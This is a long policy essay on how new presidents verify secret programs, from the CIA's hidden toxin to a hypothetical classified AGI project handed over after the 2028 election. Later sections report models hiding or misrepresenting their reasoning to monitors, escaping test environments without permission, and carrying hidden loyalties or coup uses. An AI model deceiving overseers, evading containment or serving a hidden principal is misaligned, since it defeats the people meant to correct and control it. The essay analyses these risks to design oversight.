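Senator Walter Mondale asked whether someone senior had secretly told the officers to ignore the president. Sayre Stevens, who led the CIA's internal investigation, had found no evidence of this. He thought the technical staff were so impressed by the toxin's value that they "simply could not bear to have it destroyed". Helms called the episode "an aberration", according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*. He may have been right, but William Colby, the CIA director in 1975, admitted that he could not rule out that another officer had hidden something elsewhere.

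The records also don't account for all the toxin in the vault. A CIA list from February 1970 showed 5.2 grams of shellfish toxin at Fort Detrick, and the agency already had half a gram in its own laboratory. The Army's list showed 2.8 grams. Even if all 8.5 grams ended up in the vault, about 2.5 grams found there remain unexplained. Colby did not know where the extra toxin had come from. The cans carried a warning not to use the contents unless "P600" directed it, and nobody Stevens asked at the CIA knew who or what P600 was.

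The Defense Department was more careful with its own stocks. On 9 January 1970 it directed the six Fort Detrick laboratories in writing to list all their biological agents and munitions, and later messages added toxins, an official told the Church Committee. The Army then destroyed its stocks by elaborate procedures, partly in public. But its inventory did not include the toxin that Fort Detrick was holding for the CIA.

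### How the store came to light

The CIA found the toxin with help from its officers' recollections, rather than through an audit or a routine inspection. From 1973 its directors had repeatedly told employees to report any past activity that might be questionable. In late April 1975 an officer who was not directly involved in the project mentioned the agency's work with Fort Detrick. Stevens began looking for records, but there were few. Investigators needed the project's code name to trace the files, and Colby did not know it until one of his officers remembered it.

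The CIA's inspector general, its internal investigator, had described the project in a 1963 report. When Stevens first asked about the project, employees told him it was less serious than the report suggested. He admitted that he had not pursued the matter vigorously enough. Gottlieb had also destroyed some records in 1972. Colby later wrote to the Church Committee to clarify that he had been referring to files on drugs, bacteriological agents and chemical agents in general. He doubted that the lost files had contained much about the toxin.

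Investigators reached the vault only about four weeks after the first tip. Before that, the toxin had gone unreported for five years, although about 15 people had access to the vault at some point. Nixon's officials could not have warned Ford about it, because the most senior of them did not know. In the WPA Film Library's *NPACT coverage of Church Committee Hearings* (1975), Helms testified that he had always believed such agents were at Fort Detrick, apart from a small number of suicide pills and similar items.

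Colby concluded that the agency had the necessary controls but had not applied them. That was generous, because nobody had put the order in writing for the staff, counted the stock or checked that it was gone.

### Bad news about the A-12

The A-12 was a secret attack aircraft that General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas were developing for the Navy. When Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney asked how the program was doing, he received a badly wrong answer, although nobody had disobeyed a president.

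In December 1989 Cheney ordered a review of four aircraft programs, including the A-12. That same month the Navy accepted a major design review of the A-12 even though the contractors had not finished the work, according to *Events Surrounding the Navy's A-12 Aircraft Program* (1992) by the GAO, Congress's audit agency. On 26 April 1990 Cheney told Congress that the A-12 would fly by early 1991 and that the contractors would complete development within the contract's price ceiling. Thirty-six days later, according to GAO's *Navy's A-12 Avenger*, the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be much later, that costs would exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb, and that the aircraft could not meet some of its performance requirements.

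Navy Secretary Lawrence Garrett ordered an inquiry in July. It found that the contractors had seen "increasing cost and schedule variances" but had not told the Navy promptly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* adds that some Pentagon officials knew about the problems but were reluctant to challenge their superiors, and that someone put away a report on the problems and forgot it. Secrecy also kept out officials under Cheney and Garrett who might have asked questions.

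The Pentagon's inspector general did not begin a review until October 1990, after the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee asked for one. According to the Department of Defense report on that review, the problems put the program's survival in serious doubt. John Betti, the under secretary in charge of buying weapons, resigned in December, two days after the inspector general's office testified about the A-12. Abba (2026), who was the Pentagon's senior analyst of contract performance at the time, examines in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* why the trouble seemed so sudden and what part his own supervisor played. He was close to the events, but he is also describing a dispute in his own office.

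Cheney canceled the A-12 on 7 January 1991, after the Pentagon had spent about $3 billion. By then the Navy expected the development contract to cost $7.5 billion, and the contractors expected $5.4 billion. The first flight had slipped from June 1990 to September 1992, according to GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material*. The contractors sued over the cancellation, and Government Executive's *Cheney decision on aircraft could cost Navy billions* (2000) reported that the Navy might end up paying $4 billion.

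Contractors on public programs also hide bad news, so secrecy was not the only cause. But secrecy excluded some of the people best placed to notice what was being hidden. Cheney's review could not make up for their absence because it relied on information from the program. A new president faces the same problem when asking the people in a program whether they have carried out an order.

### What Congress must hear

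Congress is the main outside check on secret programs. Under the U.S. Code, the Pentagon must notify the defense committees at least 30 days before starting a special access program, and normally 14 days before changing its classification or making its secrets public. The code also describes a yearly report on each program's cost and main milestones. But according to a note in the code, a 2016 law, as amended through December 2024, ended the requirement to send these reports at the end of 2021. The committees can still ask for the information.

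Other laws cover programs outside the Pentagon. The broadest is a 2022 provision of the U.S. Code, *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law*, which applies even to programs set up at the president's direction.

| Type of program | Who in Congress must be told | Main limit or safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon special access program | Defense committees | Only the chairs and senior minority members get the withheld details of a waived program |
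| Special access program in most other departments | Congressional leaders and the relevant committees | The department may omit details from a report but must still give them to the same people |
| Sensitive program that no other law covers | The four party leaders in the House and Senate | Officials may not spend money on it before briefing them |
| Covert action | Intelligence committees | In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight congressional leaders |

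The rule on covert action grew out of a December 1974 law that required the president to find that an operation was important to national security and to report it to Congress. The president must now also put this finding in writing and report significant changes to an operation.

These duties continue after inauguration day because they belong to whoever holds the office. Since December 2021 the law has also barred the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence from cutting the defense committees' access to classified programs, according to PolicyRisk's *Programs Managed Under Alternative Compensatory Control Measures*. Legislators who already know about a program can therefore question the new administration about it. But a new Congress meets on 3 January, and if control of a chamber changes, its committee chairs change too. For a waived program, this could remove several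 of the few legislators who know the details.

Congress still depends on the executive branch to disclose programs and describe them honestly. The reporting laws do not require officials to prove that a canceled program has stopped. They mostly cover budgets and new programs, and keeping the toxin in the CIA's vault required neither money nor a new approval.

Inspectors general can investigate their departments and do not have to leave when the president does. But the president can remove them, and the secretary of defense can block some Pentagon investigations on national security grounds. Days after taking office in January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. Even an inspector general protected from removal and interference needs to know where to look. The CIA's inspector general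 knew about the Fort Detrick project in 1963, but that did not help anyone find the toxin after 1970.

### A procedure for checking an order

A president can get better evidence by planning the check when giving the order. The toxin case suggests five parts:

1. **A written order.** It should say what must stop or be destroyed and name every agency, building and contractor it covers. It should also say who can grant an exception. Drafting it may take a few days, and the document could leak.
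2. **A named official.** One person should be responsible for confirming in writing that the work is done. This costs almost no secrecy if that person already has access. But a new president's own appointee may have to wait for Senate confirmation, so a holdover may have to start the job.
3. **An inventory.** Staff should list everything before they destroy or move any of it, including material they hold for another agency. The Army's Fort Detrick list is dated 39 days after the Defense Department asked for it. A complete list would be very useful to a spy, so officials should make few copies.
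4. **A deadline.** If it is too short, staff may destroy records or material that someone has good reason to keep. If it is too long, they have more time to move things. Requests for exceptions should therefore have an earlier deadline. In 1975 medical researchers asked Colby not to destroy the toxin, so Gordon's wish to save it was not absurd. He should have had to put it to someone with the authority to decide.
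5. **An outside inspection.** The inspector should not work for the program or report to its manager, and should be free to open rooms, test samples and question junior staff. This means giving at least one more person access, and probably several weeks of work. Testing matters because the CIA had relied on the labels and had not tested the toxin by the time Colby testified.

For a small program, the process might take two or three months. A president who needs to stop something dangerous can order an immediate halt and do the inventory and inspection afterward.

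The procedure would probably have caught the toxin, since the vault measured only about 8 by 10 feet. It would work less well against people determined to hide something who had more than one place to put it. To catch them, a president also needs insiders who will speak up, as the CIA officer did in April 1975, and a lawful way for them to report to someone outside the program.

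## How far the weapons record applies to a classified AGI project

As of early December 2026, the United States has no publicly known classified AGI project. The government buys AI from private companies, sees some of their models before release, and funds a large program that applies AI to science. The companies own the most capable systems and have not released all of them. A secret project could begin before the 2028 election, or one may already exist.

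### What the government runs, funds and can see

In the order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, Trump compared it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, reported that it is a $5 billion mission and that Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, would lead 13 projects in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. These projects were publicly announced and use AI for research, so Genesis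 as the public knows it is not a classified AGI project.

The name of the Pentagon's main AI office could mislead a newcomer. It became the Super Intelligence Office after Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the change marks no new technical milestone (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The office runs existing tools such as the Maven Smart System, command software built by Palantir. Its website now lists only two officials, and in November Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven. A reorganization could explain both, so they are poor evidence of a hidden project, but a future transition team would struggle to learn from public sources whom to ask.

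The June 2026 executive order offers the government an early look at some commercial models. Agencies run a classified test of how well models can hack, and the NSA director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Companies may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing. The 30 days count back from a release, so the government might never see a model that a company keeps for its own staff.

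In a memo from the same month, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (The White House, 2026), Trump told the security agencies to buy frontier models from several vendors and to make sure that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly alter a system the armed forces depend on.

On 29 September the heads of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a two-page safety accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on each model, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

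| Arrangement | What the government gets | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | AI research at national laboratories and elsewhere | Presidential order and funding from Congress |
| Early access | Up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it | Presidential order and the companies' consent |
| National security memo | Commercial models that vendors cannot switch off | Presidential memo and contracts |
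| September accord | A promise of controls and audits | The companies' word |

Presidential memos can be short-lived. Trump's replaced one that Biden had issued less than two years earlier.

Some of the June memo would fit a classified AGI project. It called for a classified annex within 90 days, by early September, and a plan to build high-security computing centers. It also lets agencies develop AI themselves where a commercial product would not be secure enough. But agencies would need much the same things just to run commercial models on secret data. A new data center big enough to train a frontier model would be hard to hide, but it would not be hard to hide a secret contract for work inside a company's existing data center.

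### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government depends on companies it does not control. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes AI as a technology that the United States "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, assess the June memo in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*.

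They trace the memo's contract terms to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company refused to drop two contract limits that barred using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel label, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's label by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

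Nguyen thinks the memo settles who controls a model once the government has it. It doesn't settle whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress decides what the model may lawfully do. If nobody resolves that before January 2029, a new president will take over the contracts with the question still open.

### What the companies have not released

In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than any they have released. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described models that were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release these models. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want to stop training new models. The companies are also debating whether to keep future frontier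 models for internal use.

The sources were anonymous, and some want their employers to slow down. But neither company's reply, as Mills reports it, disputed the main point. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. An Anthropic mathematician also used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is public evidence of what such models can do.

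Mills also reports that none of these models yet surpasses people in virtually every field. AGI is a lower standard, and the companies' best internal systems may be close to it. If so, the nearest thing to an AGI project in the United States is private. Companies keep such work secret to protect their trade secrets, and the sitting president may not know much about it either.

### Three proposals for a government project

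Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 in *The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the US government to conclude that a startup could not protect AGI from Chinese spies or be trusted to command it. The AI companies could take part without becoming government property. They might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge "voluntarily" into a joint venture, with a few hundred core researchers moving to a secure site.

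The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further in its November 2024 annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI, with multiyear contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data center companies.

The third proposal came from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, whose *Memos to the President* asked the incoming Trump administration for several "Manhattan-styled programs" at once. One would be an AGI computing cluster on a military base, with a general in charge and the president's AI czar overseeing it. A small team of technology strategists would work for the vice president's office.

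No classified AGI project is publicly known to exist. The government has grown closer to the AI companies through contracts, early access and help with security, much as Aschenbrenner expected, but the companies have not merged and still compete. His forecast has two years left to run. In June, Trump suggested going further, telling reporters that the public could become a partner in AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes this as partial government ownership.

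None of the three proposals deals with a change of president. The omission is surprising in Aschenbrenner's essay, because he expected AI systems to be rapidly improving their successors by 2028 or 2029, and a handover falls in the middle of that period. In a footnote, he observes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. That would inform Congress, but confirmations can take months, so a new president would rely on holdovers for longer. The think tank's idea of a team under the vice president would have helped Truman, but it would not help a challenger who wins an election.

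### A system that changes during the transition

The two bomb designs that Truman heard about in April 1945 were the two that the United States dropped in August. An AGI project, by contrast, might replace its main model in the 74 days between the 2028 election and the inauguration. According to Mills, recent advances have shocked the AI companies' own researchers. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts now think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up AI research. If they are even partly right, a president-elect who gets one full briefing in November could take office with a wrong idea of what the system can do. By then, the project might also have stopped using the model whose safety tests the briefing described.

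Forecasts like these have often been wrong, and a better model does not give the government a new power until agencies have bought it, secured it and connected it to other systems. In June Trump gave agencies 120 days, longer than a presidential transition, just to revise their buying procedures so that they could adopt new models quickly. This objection is strong for the armed forces but much weaker inside the project, where staff can use a new model the day it is ready. Capabilities are therefore the part of a briefing that goes out of date fastest. Who can give the system orders and what it is connected to should change more slowly, and are at least as important for a new president to know.

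### Copies

The CIA's shellfish toxin stayed hidden for five years, but it was in one vault, and once investigators found it they could measure how much there was. Model weights can be in many places at once, and copying them leaves the original intact, so an inventory would not reveal that a copy had been made. A president who ordered the project to delete a model could confirm that the known copies were gone, but could not rule out another copy on a company's backup system or held by a former official.

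Bomb designs could be copied, as model weights can, and Soviet spies did copy them. Weights are useless without computing power, just as the designs were without plutonium, but anyone can rent computing power, and running one copy of a model takes far less of it than training the model did. Running thousands of copies, as a government might want to, takes a large data center, so inspectors would do better to track chips than to look for a file. They could catch large-scale misuse this way, but probably not someone who had secretly kept a single copy for later.

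Copying also gives a new president options that Eisenhower did not have with the hydrogen bomb. Outside testers can examine an exact copy of the model while the project continues. If the project keeps older versions, the president can order it to go back to one that people understand better.

### A private owner

Private firms did much of the work on the atomic bomb, and they still make parts for nuclear weapons. But as Aschenbrenner notes, the government never lets them possess a complete weapon. An AI company, by contrast, has the finished product, employs the people who understand it, and sells versions of it to the public. Its chief executive may stay in the job through several presidencies.

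An outgoing president might answer every question honestly and still leave out the most important facts, because the company had never told him. A president-elect would therefore have to hear from the company as well. That could be an advantage, because a company can contradict an official who describes its model wrongly, whereas Truman had nobody outside the project to check what Stimson and Groves told him. But a company that wants to keep a large contract, or that has shareholders to think about, as Anthropic now does, may not volunteer that its best model is hard to control.

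Presidents do have power over contractors. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic and take its business elsewhere, but it could not make the company accept its terms. The June memo tells agencies to keep several suppliers so that no single company can dictate terms to them. Having several suppliers also gives a new president more sources of advice, since rival companies can judge each other's claims. A merged project of the kind Aschenbrenner forecast would remove both the choice of suppliers and the advice from rivals.

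### Officials who might refuse

Every secret program in the weapons record needed many people to carry out orders. Air Force commanders in 1945 wanted formal authority before they would drop an atomic bomb on a city. A president who gave a plainly illegal order would have needed officers, lawyers and technicians to obey it, and any of them could have refused, resigned or told Congress. AGI could do much of their work, such as writing plans, searching intercepted messages or running a cyberattack, and a president might find it easy to choose the few people still involved for their loyalty.

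Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon has already asked OpenAI for an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", a phrase disclosed through a public records lawsuit. Such a request can be innocent, because a model that will not discuss explosives is of little use to an army. But a refusal rate does not distinguish silly refusals from ones that a conscientious officer would also make.

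AI might also obey the law more reliably than people do. Developers can train a model to refuse certain orders no matter who gives them, and can test it on thousands of examples, which isn't possible with a military officer. Officials also sometimes use their discretion badly. The CIA's chemists kept the toxin against Nixon's order because they could not bear to lose it, whereas an AI might have had it destroyed as ordered.

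Whether the system obeys a new president then depends on how it identifies the people it should obey. Officers know that a new president has taken over at noon on 20 January because they follow the news and have sworn to support the Constitution, whereas software relies on accounts, permissions and training set up earlier. The June memo defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" but does not explain how to build that succession into a system, or who should update it when the presidency changes hands.

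### When the experts disagree about safety

Before Eisenhower took office, nuclear scientists were bitterly divided over whether the country should have a hydrogen bomb, but nobody thought the device might mislead the people testing it. The explosion in the Mike test was about twice as powerful as expected, but afterward everyone could agree on the measurement.

Tests of an advanced model may not settle an argument in the same way. Researchers have monitored models partly by reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher told her that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A good test result could then mean either that the model is safe or that it recognized the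 test, so two competent officials could give a president-elect opposite advice based on the same result.

An open disagreement is still better for a new president than a false consensus. Truman heard no dissent in his first briefing, whereas Nixon could weigh a space project properly because the CIA and the Air Force disagreed about it. A president-elect can also understand some of the evidence about containment without technical training. Mascellino reports, for example, that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organizations' systems without permission. Companies published these incidents, but in a compartmented project the same news might reach only a few dozen people, and the manager who decides what the president-elect hears would often be the person with the most to lose from it.

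### Better informed than Truman

The best reason to doubt that the history of secret weapons has much to teach about AGI is that a new president can learn about AI without relying on officials. Truman had never seen anything like an atomic bomb before he became responsible for one, but whoever wins in 2028 will have used AI models, and so will the winner's family, staff and donors. Thousands of researchers outside the government study these models and publish what they find, and any president-elect could call some of them for an explanation that no official has shaped.

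This advantage covers only part of what a new president needs to know. A president can learn roughly what the technology can do from public models, but not which secret systems an agency has connected a model to, what instructions it is following or who has access. Johnson, for example, knew what a nuclear weapon was but still had to learn about Eisenhower's instructions to commanders.

Experience with public models could mislead a president-elect if the best ones are secret. The gap that Mills describes is already large, and it would grow if companies kept their frontier models for internal use. The winner of the 2028 election might then judge a classified system by a much weaker one that has been on sale for a year.

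### Two opposite dangers

A handover can go wrong because the people leaving office keep too much control, or because the person in office has too much.

Outgoing officials could mislead a successor without meaning to, as Stimson and Groves misled Truman by treating the use of the bomb as settled. With AGI, an outgoing team would have some new ways to bind the next president. It could train a model to resist certain policies, show the president-elect only the test results that make the project look safe, or sign contracts that are expensive to leave. Some officials might do this with good intentions, believing that the winner is too reckless to be trusted with the system. The elected president would then not fully control what the government does.

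Presidents have always left commitments to their successors, and a new president can cancel a contract or order a model retrained. But retraining takes time, and the staff who would do it may be the ones who built in the restrictions. Whoever retrains the model would also have to know that the restrictions were there.

The opposite danger is a leader whom nobody can check. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research group Forethought published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this protection. They worry about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that ordinary testing would miss, and a small group having sole access to the strongest capabilities. Their remedies include rules against AI helping with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties,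 and giving several independent bodies access to powerful systems.

A president who has just lost an election still commands any classified AGI project until the inauguration, and has more reason than at any other time to misuse it. The winner then takes over a system whose abilities few outsiders know, with the right to replace many of the officials who might object to how it is used. Inspectors general are a weak safeguard at that point, as the dismissals of January 2025 showed. A system secretly loyal to a predecessor, or to someone at the company, could also remain so after the inauguration, because the new president would receive the same weights.

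The most serious objection to this scenario is that taking over a country requires more than planning and hacking. Somebody also has to hold buildings, command troops and get judges, governors and banks to go along. In January 2029 humans will probably still hold most of the weapons, and they can refuse to take part. Davidson and his co-authors' argument is strongest for a later period, when machines do much of the fighting. AI could do damage sooner in a closer election, for example by helping one side spy on election officials or forge evidence during a disputed count.

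Aschenbrenner draws nearly the opposite lesson from similar fears. He thinks the chief executive of a private company could use superintelligence to overthrow the government, and he would rather rely on courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders. He adds in a footnote that the chief executive would not need the company's employees, because AI would already be doing most of their jobs. But such AI can also replace many of the officials he is counting on to refuse, so he makes a better case for government control as protection against spies and theft than as protection against coups.

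Horowitz approves of the June memo's making commanders and agency heads responsible for AI. But he says this works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that the current White House does. A reader who trusts this administration can have the same worry about the next one, since nobody knows who will inherit the memo.

Reducing either of the two dangers increases the other. Giving a new president full control at noon on 20 January protects the election result, but it leaves nobody able to stop an abuse. If Congress, a court or a company can block some uses of the system, the new president is less able to abuse it but also less free to carry out the policies voters chose. A company's veto is the hardest to defend, because nobody elected the company.

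Agreeing on limits before the election would partly solve this problem. Suppose the sitting president and Congress agree in early 2028 that nobody may use the system to interfere with vote counting, the courts or the transfer of power. Neither party would know yet whom the rule would restrain, and it would bind the outgoing president during the transition as much as the new one afterward. If officials added the same rule in December, after their side had lost, the winner would have good reason to distrust it.

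## A handover plan for a classified AGI project after the 2028 election

In this hypothetical example, the president sets up a classified AGI project in 2027. A private company trains and runs its model under contract at two guarded computing sites. An official at the Department of Energy directs the work, and about 600 people have access. On 7 November 2028, voters elect a governor who has never held a federal clearance. She takes office on Saturday, 20 January 2029, and her hundredth day is 30 April.

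Suppose also that Congress and the sitting president agreed on the rules early in 2028, before anyone knew whom the rules would restrain. An executive order would be enough for the briefings and paperwork, since the winner could not rescind it before taking office. But the outgoing president could rescind it the day after the election, so any rule that restrains the outgoing administration has to be in a statute.

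### Before the election

The president could tell the nominees everything, tell them only that the project exists, or tell them nothing. A full briefing would give the eventual winner two more months to think and might stop a nominee from promising to ban what the government is building, but it would also reveal the secret to the losing nominee.

Under the plan, nominees normally hear nothing about the project. The career intelligence officers who brief them on foreign affairs add a session on what public AI models can do, how far China has got, and which decisions about AI a new president is likely to face. If a nominee still makes a promise that conflicts with the project, she can change her mind in office and accept the criticism.

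The exception is when one nominee already knows about the project, as Vice President Nixon knew about the Cuban program in 1960. In that case, the president tells the other nominee in person, in a few sentences, that the project exists.

Each campaign also submits two names for clearance by 1 October, so that the winner has aides who can attend the November briefings. By 1 September the director gives the president a calendar of every major step due between October and April. The calendar is due this early because a training run is easy to move by three weeks in September but harder to move just before the election. In 1952, the people around Truman failed to move the Mike test in the last days of the campaign.

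### Two briefings and a list

Within a few days of the result, the sitting president tells the president-elect about the project in person, as Bush told Obama about Olympic Games. On 13 November the director and the company's chief scientist brief her and the vice president-elect for two hours. They use a single page that covers what the system can do now, who can give it orders, which decisions are due before March, and what will happen with each decision if she does nothing. Stimson and Groves gave Truman 26 pages that did not plainly set out what would happen if he did nothing.

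A week later, three people from outside the project brief her without the managers in the room. They have had access since August, so they can speak from their own inspection. The nearest public precedent is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

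A president-elect is not a competitor, so that reason does not apply to her. The outside team may tell her anything it has seen, and it also gives her a list of what it asked for and did not get.

The choice of outsiders will affect what the president-elect hears. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and familiarity with those ideas strongly predicted how much risk people saw. A team of only catastrophic risk specialists would probably give a more alarming briefing than a team of general machine learning researchers. The plan calls for one of each, and she picks the third member from people who have already had access.

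On 1 December she receives a list of what she is about to take over. The director and the company's chief executive both sign it, because each may know things the other doesn't.

| Item | What the list must include | Problem it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every authorized copy, including backups and older versions, and who holds it | A copy that one organization keeps for another, like the CIA's toxin at Fort Detrick |
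| Computing sites | Places, numbers of chips, and logs of what they ran | Work that nobody approved |
| Access holders | Names, and whether each person can use the model, change it or give it orders | Accounts that former officials or company staff keep |
| Permitted uses | Agencies and outside systems connected to the model, and the instructions in force | A standing permission that nobody mentions |
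| Safety tests | Every test that staff started, with its date, model version and result | Managers who report only the good results |

### How fast a briefing goes out of date

If a measured ability doubles every d days, it grows by a factor of 2^(74/d) during the 74-day transition. The best-known such measure is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model is expected to complete at a given rate, usually 50%.

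METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR expanded its task set and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, according to the LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. The plan's main case uses that figure. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth was still exponential and that the doubling time on the earlier plot was four months.

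| Doubling time | Basis | Growth from election to inauguration | Growth from election to hundredth day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 213 days (seven months) | METR's trend since 2019 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 66 days | Twice the pace of the main case | 2.2 times | 6.2 times |
| 30 days | Stress test | 5.5 times | 56 times |

In the main case, a system that could do 100-hour tasks on election day could do tasks of about 148 hours by the inauguration. With a 30-day doubling time, it could do tasks of about 550 hours, and the November briefing would describe a much weaker system than the one the new president takes over.

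The faster cases are worth planning for. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They now forecast that 2027 will bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather keep them than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. If they are right, these systems will exist before the 2028 election.

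The time horizon leaves out a lot. METR built its earlier tasks mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity work that a computer can score, and compared the models with people who had little background on the project. Its published figures cover only public models, so a secret system could be well ahead of those figures. Models do worse on work that needs judgment. In the November update, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of other models useful, though Newsroom America adds that newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such work within a year. The measure also doesn't show whether a system deceives its testers or whose orders it follows, which matter more to a new president than its coding skill.

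Equal growth in task length also doesn't mean equal growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the plot misleads people about real work. At an 80 percent success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those models managed inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

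These are good reasons not to treat the time horizon as a measure of danger. The plan uses it only to decide how often to update the president-elect, and the doubling time is what matters for that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, while the horizons were much less certain.

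Suppose the managers update her whenever the measure has grown by a quarter, an arbitrary but workable threshold. In the main case she would get an update every 42 days, including one around Christmas. With a 30-day doubling time, she would need one every 10 days. In either case she gets a corrected list and a last briefing in the week before the inauguration.

### Steps that cannot be undone

The plan puts special limits on four steps during the transition: starting a training run larger than any before it, letting the model act on outside networks without a person approving each action, putting the model to a new military use, and giving the weights to anyone new. Staff can later delete a newly trained model or withdraw its permissions, but that wouldn't recover a stolen copy or undo what the model did while it had access.

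The outgoing president could carry on as normal during the 74 days, freeze all such steps, or go ahead only after consulting the winner. Carrying on as normal lets the president use the full legal powers of the office and keep pace with rivals. A freeze protects the successor's choices but could delay progress by up to two and a half months.

The plan requires the outgoing president to give the president-elect seven days' notice, hear her objections, and record why the step cannot wait until March. Truman could have consulted Eisenhower this way in 1952 by sending Snapp to Augusta before the Mike test instead of after it. Because the president-elect cannot stop the step, an independent board must also approve it. Staff may finish a training run that began before the election, but they may not deploy the new model without the board's approval. Halting a run, closing an account or fixing a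 security flaw requires no consultation.

The board comes from Hastings-Woodhouse's published design for an AGI project under direct government control. She concentrates on how to stop the project if it goes wrong, whereas the proposals from Aschenbrenner, the congressional commission and the Special Competitive Studies Project dealt mainly with who should build AGI. Under her detailed design, Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to permit or forbid the project's main steps. Before each step, the technical teams would have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

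Her checkpoints come before and after the main phase of training, before staff use a model internally, and whenever the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. Passing each checkpoint would require a supermajority of the board. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, but longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. She accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, so her rules would probably delay AGI.

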